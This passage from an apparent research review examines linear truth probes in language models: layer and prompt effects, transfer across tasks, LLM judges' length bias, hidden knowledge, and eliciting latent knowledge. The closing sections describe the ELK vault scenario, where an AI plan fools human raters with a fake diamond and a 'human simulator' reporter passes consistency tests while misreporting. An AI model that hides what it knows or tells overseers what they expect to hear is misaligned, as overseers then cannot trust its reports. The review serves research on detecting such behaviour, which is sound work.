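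The two directions of Bürger and colleagues account for this change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the hidden states and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. These shares roughly track the squared lengths in the formula, so the formula predicts a reversal at layer 7, little or no ranking at layer 12 and correct rankings in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a general property of how models represent truth.

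Depth has the opposite effect when the *question* is negated. Jang and colleagues' frozen readout worked halfway through the network but failed near the end. Probing an earlier layer avoids that problem, but if the layer is too early, the probe also picks up the statement's polarity. The best range also depends on the task, because truth becomes readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts. At layer 12, a probe for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an AUROC of only about 0.65.

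The layer account does not explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, where the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B would predict success. The older model may have represented negation less well, or their neural-network probes may have fitted the training statements too closely.

### What an instruction to judge correctness changes

Most truth probes use bare statements, with no question attached. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. Probes fitted with and without this instruction had the almost perpendicular directions described earlier. A probe fitted to bare statements was less accurate on statements with the instruction. For simple facts, accuracy fell sharply, but only at certain layers. For one-step arithmetic, the probe's ranking of statements weakened but did not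 collapse.

The instruction also helped probes transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted to one-step arithmetic ranked simple factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96 without an instruction and 1.00 with one. A probe fitted to two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to facts without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. In the two Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly when probes fitted to counting cities were tested on simple facts.

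Poulis and colleagues tested which part of the prompt changed the directions and improved transfer. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave directions close to those for bare statements. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Green table running bright." changed the directions less than the real question did. It also produced no similar gain in transfer. The full effect seems to depend on having both the question and "Answer:".

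A probe may transfer between sums and facts because the hidden state after "Answer:" already contains the answer the model is about to give. A correct sum and a correct fact would then both lead towards "Yes", and the probe would detect this shared signal. The directions agreed closely even when the instructions asked for different words, including True/False and Yes/No, so the signal is probably not tied to one word. It could still represent any affirmative reply. Poulis and colleagues did not reverse the meanings of the words or analyse the models' outputs, so their experiment can't distinguish a clearer verdict from an upcoming "Yes".

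### Is there one truth direction or many?

Studies disagree about how widely truth probes transfer. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that probes transferred better when trained on more than 40 datasets, and concluded that a single linear boundary may separate true from false across tasks.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also found broad transfer. They attribute the failure on negation to weaker models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. Of six topics, the probes beat chance on none in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements beat chance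 on every topic when tested on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

The probes also generalized to question answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.3 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly. When Bao and colleagues kept only the 80.3 percent of answers that the probe rated as probably true, 64.1 percent of those were correct. These figures imply that the filter removed about 35 percent of the wrong answers and 7 percent of the right ones, so the probe detected something relevant but missed most of the errors.

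In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the answers were correct. Probes transferred well among three datasets of factual questions but poorly between most other pairs, such as biology and arithmetic. Neither a single probe trained on six datasets nor the best weighted combination of those datasets' separate probes worked well on the seventh.

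"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this geometry. Most pairs of probe directions in Qwen2.5-7B had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 0 means perpendicular. But random directions in its 3,584-dimensional hidden states would typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 would indicate a substantial shared component. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

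Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording looks unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. Unlike the other teams, they trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on text altered the same way, so a change in the truth direction can't explain a lower score.

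In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it further than predictability alone would suggest. Negation had almost no effect. This fits the account of Bürger and colleagues, in which negated statements are still separable along their own direction. Haller and colleagues likewise attribute the earlier failures on negation to the trained probes.

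Some of the decline may reflect damage to the statements. A typo can make a city's name unrecognisable, and a mistranslation can make a true statement false. The separation also declined for MMLU questions whose original versions the model had answered correctly, but this does not show that the model understood the altered versions.

### What could explain the disagreement

The three 2025 studies measured different things.

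| | Bao and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues | Haller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Mostly statements and answers written by others | The model's own answers | Altered statements and question–answer pairs |
| Layer | An early-middle layer (12 in Llama-3.1-8B) | The last layer, or three quarters of the way | The best layer for each model and probe |
| Test | A new sentence form or task | A new task | The same kind of altered text |
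| Comparison | Chance | A probe trained on the new task | The unaltered text |

The choice of baseline alone could reverse a conclusion about whether a probe generalises. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.65 on a new task, and a probe trained on that task has 0.85. The first probe generalises by Bao and colleagues' standard, since it beats the chance level of 0.5, but by Azizian and colleagues' standard it has lost 0.20.

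The choice of task explains much of the remaining difference between these results. Azizian and colleagues found good transfer only between datasets of factual recall, which is close to the knowledge that Bao and colleagues tested. Poulis and colleagues found a similar limit using supplied statements. Probes for simple facts transferred to negations and pairs of facts, but not to claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. On these five-city claims, a probe trained on a version that listed two cities had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore available, but the direction learned from the simpler task did not capture it.

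The choice of layer probably matters more for negation than for the other results. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the general and polarity-sensitive directions are about equally strong. That balance might explain why the probe succeeded on four of six topics, and a later layer might have succeeded on all six. Their trend across models could therefore partly reflect how early each model completes the shift toward the general direction. Layer is a poor explanation for the failures in Azizian and colleagues' study, because the last layer and the one three quarters of the way through gave similar results.

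The prompt could matter in two ways. Poulis and colleagues showed that an instruction to judge correctness changes the direction. When a model writes its own answer, the hidden state at the end also reflects how it wrote that answer. Villuri and colleagues found that length, format and completeness predicted the correctness of written conclusions better than a probe did. If wrong answers look different in arithmetic and biology, probes could learn different surface signs of failure for each task. Azizian and colleagues did not test this.

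The evidence supports a shared truth direction for simple factual statements in the middle layers of capable models if the probe's training data include negations, but it does not support a universal one. Poulis and colleagues come closest to a decisive experiment because they varied task, layer and prompt together. However, their largest model had 9 billion parameters, and they supplied every statement rather than having the models generate them.

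### Controls for a probe result

Removing the directions in which instructions differ can correct a probe's readout, but researchers first need to know whether format affects it. Five controls test different explanations for a high probe score.

- *Cross the formats with the labels.* Each layout should contain both classes in equal proportions, so that knowing the layout gives no help in guessing the label. For a correctness probe, "Yes" should mean correct in half of the examples and incorrect in the other half. Statistical correction afterwards is a poor substitute, because it can't separate a format from a label that always accompanies it.
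- *Hold out whole formats.* A random split puts every layout in both the training and the test data, so it rewards a probe for memorising them. Devbunova's second probe would face a harder test on a fifth set of prompts, such as programming problems, with examples from both evaluation and deployment.
- *Negate the statement and the question separately.* Negating the statement exposes a probe that tracks whether two things go together, and negating the question exposes one that tracks the output word. The scores should include AUROC, which distinguishes a reversed ranking from a missing one.
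- *Shuffle the labels.* A probe trained on randomly reassigned labels should score at chance on new items. If it doesn't, the test data have leaked into training or the evaluation is faulty. This control cannot detect a confound, because shuffling breaks the label's link with the format as well as its link with the verdict. The reasoning probe passed easily: none of 5,000 shuffles matched its score.
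- *Compare the probe with text-only baselines.* A classifier that receives only the length, the number of options or the words of the prompt shows how much of the score requires no access to the model. Bao and colleagues used a related check, training probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.00 for the trained model, so the signal came from the model's training. Training also teaches a model to represent layout and grammar, however, so this check can't replace the crossed design.

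## When a probe beats the stated answer, whose verdict is it?

A probe can pass every control for layout and grammar and still not show the model's verdict, because the probe does some computation itself. Suppose a model is asked which of two numbers is larger, 37 or 52, and its hidden state encodes both. A linear probe trained on the correct answers can give the first number a weight of −1 and the second a weight of +1. Its score is then 52 − 37 = 15, which is positive, so the probe correctly picks the second number. But the probe did the subtraction, and the model may never have compared the numbers.

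The same doubt arises whenever a probe trained on correct answers does better than the model's stated answers. The model may have reached the right verdict and failed to state it, or the probe may have learned to compute a verdict that the model never reached.

### Decodable, influential and used

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to run together.

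- Information is *decodable* if a probe can predict the right answer from the hidden states.
- A hidden state is *influential* if changing it changes the stated answer.
- Information is *used* if the model relied on it when it produced its own answer.

Jang and colleagues added their readout direction to the model's hidden states, and its answers changed. This shows that the direction can influence the answers, but not that the model normally uses it, because an artificial edit can push a hidden state somewhere no ordinary prompt would. To show use, they would also have needed evidence that the answers depend on that direction when nobody intervenes.

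Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only the first two for the LLM judges they studied. In 41 judges comparing two answers, they copied in hidden states from a run with the answers swapped. The copied state first reversed the judge's choice at a median depth of 58 percent of the layers. How early a judge's choice could be reversed had almost no relation to how much a probe improved on that judge (rank correlation 0.06). A stronger relation might be expected if the probe were recovering a verdict that forms at that depth and later gets lost.

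### Two probes on the same hidden state

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before the model names an option. The *knowledge probe* predicts the correct option, and the *prediction probe* predicts the option the model will choose. They presented each question with its options in several orders, so neither probe could score well by favouring one position.

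The table gives the accuracy of the stated answers in percent and the knowledge probe's advantage in percentage points. BBQ tests for social bias, and BBH-NLP tests language understanding and common sense.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's advantage | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |
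| BBH-NLP | 61.1 | +5.1 | 59.6 | +3.9 |
| GSM8K | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |

On the knowledge benchmarks, the probe adds almost nothing. The MMLU STEM result suggests this is because the probe, though trained to find correct answers, mostly reproduces the model's own. Qwen's knowledge probe chose the same option as the model on 89.7 percent of questions, although each was right on only about 65 percent, so they must have chosen the same wrong option on at least 24 percent. Here the probe probably does recover the model's verdict, which is often wrong.

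### What the answer key can teach a probe

Probes beat stated answers by the most on benchmarks whose answer keys follow a convention. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so a probe could gain a lot by learning to avoid the option that people commonly repeat. About half of the questions in BBQ leave out the evidence needed to choose between two people, and the right answer to those is "undetermined".

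Llama answered "undetermined" on 13 to 27 percent of the questions in the two BBQ subsets, while its knowledge probes predicted that answer on 38 to 51 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give a definite answer even when its hidden states favour abstaining. If half of the age questions call for "undetermined" and Llama gives that answer on 13 percent, it wrongly gives a definite answer on at least 37 percent of the age questions. These errors would account for nearly all of its 40 percent error rate.

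Either a preference for definite answers or ignorance of the benchmark's rule could produce this pattern. None of the four instructions that Park and colleagues tried explained when to choose "undetermined", whereas the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples. Always choosing "undetermined" would score about 50 percent, and the probe for the age questions scored 89.1, so the hidden states must distinguish questions that lack evidence from those that supply it. It is still unclear whether the model also concluded that "undetermined" was the right response, or whether the probe learned to link missing evidence to that answer from the answer key. Giving the model the rule, or a few solved examples, would make the comparison fairer.

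Directions fitted on TruthfulQA raised Llama's agreement score on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points, even though the two tests use different symbols and different numbers of options. This is evidence against the explanation that the directions capture only a convention specific to one benchmark. However, both tests reward caution, so a general preference for cautious answers would also transfer. Most other transfers between benchmarks had little effect.

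### Making the answer follow the probe

Park and colleagues measure the angle between the subspaces spanned by the two probes' weight vectors. They pair the closest directions, one from each subspace, then the closest directions perpendicular to those, and average the angles. The average was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 in late layers, close to the 88.7 degrees between random subspaces.

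Benchmarks with wider angles had larger gaps between the knowledge probe and the model. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen, where it was not statistically significant. I would expect the definitions alone to produce much of this correlation.

The gap is how often the knowledge probe and the model choose differently. The prediction probe mostly reproduces the model's choices, so if the gap is large, the two linear probes often classify the same hidden states differently and must have different weights.

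Their intervention, KAPPA, edits the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's, with the smallest possible change:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(knowledge scores − prediction scores)

The columns of W are the prediction probe's weight vectors. If there is a single weight vector w = (0, 2) and the hidden state is h = (1, −0.5), the prediction score is −1. To match a knowledge score of 3, the prediction score has to rise by 4. Dividing this increase by w's squared length, which is also 4, gives 1, so the edit adds w to h once. The new hidden state is h′ = (1, 1.5), and its prediction score is 3. In their experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 before editing one layer and by 10 before editing several.

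Editing six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to its probe's 76.3. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose only from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, although its probe reached 80.1. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA in its own words, editing one layer raised accuracy from 41.7 to 44.2 percent.

KAPPA provides evidence that the prediction directions influence the answer. It can't show that the model uses the knowledge directions, because the probe computes the knowledge scores and the edit writes them into the model. The edit could just as well write in scores from a probe for the shortest option. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B's knowledge probe was less accurate than the model itself (56.6 against 63.5 percent), and editing one layer raised agreement between the two while lowering the model's accuracy to 53.0 percent.

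### Judges that prefer the longer answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a simple surface rule. The adversarial part of LLMBar pairs an answer that people judged better with one that looks better. The table gives average agreement with the human labels for 50 open-weight judges and for a rule that doesn't use the judges.

| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Stated answers, averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
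| Always prefer the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.846 |
| Probe after removing nine surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The probe's score of 0.846 is much less impressive given that a length rule scores 0.799. The team used regression to subtract whatever length, position, formatting and similar features could predict, and a little over half of the probe's margin above chance remained. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684, nearly the same as after the regression, while the stated answers scored 0.482.

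The 0.686 could be too high, because tone or any other surface feature outside the nine could still help the probe. It could also be too low if better answers in LLMBar tend to be short for good reasons, because the regression could then remove real information about quality, as it could in the study of reasoning types.

Another experiment provides evidence against the idea that length bias merely hides a correct verdict. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the length direction from the judges' hidden states, the length bias disappeared, but agreement with human labels did not improve. If the bias had been hiding a correct verdict, removing it should have improved agreement at least somewhat. The verdict might still have been lost at another step, so the experiment doesn't rule out the idea.

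### Predicting when a probe will help

The *surface-confound score* is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the answers' lengths. Computing it requires a small labelled sample but no access to the judge.

| Benchmark | Length only | Stated answer, one order | Stated answer, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 |
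| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 |

This probe reads a simpler summary of each layer, which is why its LLMBar score is lower than 0.846. Its gain over the answer the judge stated in one order had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the surface-confound score. Where length carried no information, averaging the judge's answers over both orders worked about as well as probing and needed no labels.

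Mukherjee and Sitaram take the pattern to mean that probing helps when surface features mislead the judge's output. But the same pattern would appear if the probes had learned length, since a probe that relies on length would do well on exactly the benchmarks where length predicts the label. On RewardBench 2, the signal left after the surface controls was only 0.086 above the shuffled-label result. That puts it at roughly 0.59, below the judges' ordinary stated answers, although the controls may have removed some real signal too. A probe fitted on LLMBar also transferred badly to RewardBench 2, losing 0.29.

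To test the opposite case, the team used two sets of human ratings in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha. Judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, so there was no second answer whose length or position could affect the score. Probing gave no advantage, as predicted. But the test is weak, because the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.006 and 0.013), and neither did the probes' (0.017 and −0.053). Since the probes failed to find a verdict, the result doesn't show that the judges had already stated it. Mukherjee and Sitaram also cite earlier work in which combining scores across layers did improve single-answer ratings.

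For some purposes, such as labelling training data, it doesn't matter whose verdict the probe gives. The team trained small models on LLMBar preferences and tested them on 80 held-out pairs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.463 when trained on a judge's stated answers, 0.787 when trained on the probe's labels and 0.825 when trained on human labels.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not say

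Factual questions allow a cleaner test because researchers can compare several answers to the same question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The probes worked best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital. On TriviaQA, a probe at these tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output logits.

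Such a probe might only detect that a question is hard. To control for this, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. Because all 30 answer the same question, its difficulty cannot help the probe choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model rarely preferred the right answer, and hardly at all where the model was already mostly right. However, when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, they seldom beat the output logits unless the two tasks needed similar skills.

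Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the comparison into a definition. A model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some scoring method, is

K = share of (correct answer, incorrect answer) pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

A model has *hidden knowledge* when a score computed from its internal states gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. K is similar to AUROC but compares only answers to the same question.

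One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B usually answered "BMW".

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
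| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, even though it scores both correct answers below 0.5 and would therefore reject them in a yes-or-no classification with a 0.5 threshold.

Over about 1,700 questions, the probe's average K was 40 percent higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, because the correct answer was often missing from the samples.

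Unlike most of the loss on the logic task, this gap can't come from a threshold offset, because K depends only on the ranking. But the definition requires the internal score to beat *every* output score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. Asking the model whether a candidate was correct always did better than the two scores based on generating it, so another way of asking might do better still. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, an advantage none of the output scores had.

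Two papers try to separate what a model's hidden states reveal from what an outside observer could work out. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. In one comparison across questions, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for output probabilities and features of the question. The hidden states still carried a signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a different control, predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. If the second model's states work just as well, the probe has probably learned something about the question rather than what the first model knows.

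### True labels and the model's own answers

The choice of training labels determines which question a probe can answer.

| Training labels | Question the probe can answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from a dataset | Do the hidden states contain enough to find the right answer? | Learning the dataset's conventions |
| Whether the model's own answers were right | Is this answer likely to be an error? | Learning which questions are hard |
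| Right and wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right | Which candidate answer is better supported? | Learning which answer the model would give by default |
| The model's own ordinary answers | What would the model normally answer? | Copying the biases of those answers |

Gekhman and colleagues chose the third kind for this reason. If the wrong answers in the training data are ones the model would never give, a probe may learn how likely the model is to give an answer. If each question contributes only the model's own answer, the probe may learn whether the model usually answers questions on that subject correctly. They argue that these risks exist but don't test them. Their own training pairs combine the model's default answer with a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, which could also teach a probe to recognise the default. Their probe can't have learned only that,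 because in the Volvo example it ranked the model's usual answer next to last.

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's behaviour, uses a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers to measure how much knowledge a model retains. It reports the average probe score for correct answers. A probe that gave every answer a high score would do well on this measure, so the measure does not separate the position of the threshold from the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

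In one test, Jang and colleagues trained on the model's own answers instead of the answer key, which comes closer to capturing the model's verdict. But a probe trained to match the ordinary answer can't reveal that this answer misstates the verdict. Such a probe couldn't be trained for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task, because the model never answered NO.

A probe trained on a model's ordinary answers and a probe trained on true labels can disagree without either being faulty. Suppose the model rejects a correct answer, and the first probe predicts "incorrect" under every answer format while the second predicts "correct". The first result suggests that the model has a stable but wrong verdict. The second shows only that the model's hidden states contain enough information for a correct one.

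## What follows for eliciting latent knowledge?

*Latent knowledge* is information that a model has and could use but does not report when asked. If people know the correct answers, they can train a probe on them to find some of this knowledge. For questions that nobody can check, there are no labels for training or testing the probe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault.

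### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos they rate highly. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. To predict that video, the predictor probably had to infer that a fake would be on the pedestal, so it has information that people lack.

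Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is to use simple scenes in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would succeed in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's internal state and expresses them in human terms.
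- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple scenes people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the reporter matters. If the people labeling the training scenes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

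### Why a human simulator passes a format test

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, compares two scenes that look identical on camera. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The table adds three answer formats to this comparison.

| Scene | Reporter | Is it there? Yes or No | A for there, B for gone | Is it gone? Yes or No |
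|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Direct translator | Yes | A | No |
| Diamond safe | Human simulator | Yes | A | No |
| Diamond stolen | Direct translator | No | B | Yes |
| Diamond stolen | Human simulator | Yes | A | No |

Each row expresses a single verdict in three ways, so both reporters pass any test that changes only the format. A reporter that answered Yes, A and Yes about the same scene would fail, because those answers can't all be true. A readout of latent knowledge that people want to use across these formats must therefore give the same verdict in each. This is not sufficient, because a readout that assigns every scene the same score would also pass.

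The readout that Jang and colleagues built has the same limitation even without the expression subspace. On the questions they used, the truth is also what a well-informed person would believe, so their experiments could not show which of the two the readout tracked.

Christiano and colleagues consider a broader consistency check, which compares a reporter's answers across many scenes and penalises suspicious patterns. They suspect that a dishonest reporter could always find some false but consistent story, since otherwise the checks alone could determine the truth. They call this argument "very far from watertight", because keeping a false story consistent over many scenes might take more computation than translating honestly. Format tests offer less hope of making dishonesty take more computation, because the human simulator has to work out the person's belief only once, and wording it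 as Yes, A or No adds little work.

### Searching for truth with pairs of answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's knowledge using only consistency, not labels. Their method, *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), has four steps.

1. *Pair the answers.* Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and save the hidden state at the end of each.
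2. *Normalise.* Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state.
3. *Fit a linear probe.* The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

   loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

4. *Answer the question.* Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

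The first term of the loss penalizes inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. The second term penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe that always output 0.5 would have a perfect score. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues intended the pairing and normalisation to cancel the effect of the answer format. The two texts in a pair share a question but differ in their last word and in whether that word is the right answer. Subtracting the averages should remove the effect of the word itself and leave the effect of whether it is right. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so they scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

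Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after a threshold correction, and a supervised probe reached 83.7. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for the models' answers, so CCS was less sensitive to wording. But its loss contributed little, since a method that used the direction along which the normalised pairs differed most, with no consistency or confidence term, scored 70.1 percent.

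Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This is weak evidence about deception, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which suggests that the unusual prompt confused the model. CCS's accuracy also fell, from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, when it used hidden states from layers in the part of the network that writes the output.

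### Other features satisfy the same conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

- the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0;
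- the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two values is always 0.

The loss is zero, its lowest possible value, for any h. A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. It uses a slightly corrected version of the loss and shows that, for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training might still tend to find probes that track truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model.

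- *Distractor words.* They ended half of a set of prompts about film reviews with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", at random. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, the level of guessing. Many CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead predicted the added word perfectly.
- *A stated opinion.* They inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review.
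- *An implied opinion.* In the solved examples, Alice labelled texts correctly unless they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics.
- *Changed templates.* On TruthfulQA, adding an instruction to interpret questions literally improved accuracy.

The normalisation fails to remove Alice's opinion, as a simple case shows. Suppose one component of the hidden state is +1 when the last word matches her opinion and −1 when it doesn't. She calls half of the reviews positive, so the component averages zero over the texts that end in "positive" and over those that end in "negative". Subtracting these averages leaves the component unchanged, and a probe that uses it can have a loss close to zero. For the same reason, erasing the average effect of an instruction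 failed to repair Jang and colleagues' readout.

A supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answer was still present in the hidden states and CCS had selected something else. It is less clear what that was. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. In the prompt, everyone copies Alice's answers, which also makes her opinion the natural next word. The template experiment is the least convincing of the four because many TruthfulQA questions have a different answer when read literally, so the instruction may have changed the question and not just its format.

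Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly that adding more consistency conditions in future methods would not separate a model's knowledge from its representation of someone else's. To predict internet text, a model must represent what many kinds of people believe, and those beliefs are roughly consistent too. This is the human simulator problem again, with a probe in place of a trained reporter.

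### Repairs and harder tests

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes normalising groups of similar pairs separately. If one group contains all the reviews that Alice calls positive, the component for matching Alice's opinion is +1 for every text in that group ending in "positive", so subtracting their average removes it. This works only if the distracting feature forms the groups, because if true and false statements formed them, the same step would remove the information about truth.

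A different response is to test the probe for coherence. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and measured whether agreeing with a safe statement scored about the same as rejecting its harmful opposite. This test can expose a probe that contradicts itself, but a probe that tracks what polite people would say could still pass.

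Later label-free methods can still be misled by salient features. *Internal coherence maximization* searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested it on a deliberately arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, since mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

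*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1 models to test CCS, several prompting methods, and probes trained on easy labelled questions. In one test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. Most methods tracked the statements' political leaning instead, apparently because it was more prominent in the hidden states. They also did worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when the questions included political opinions with no right answer.

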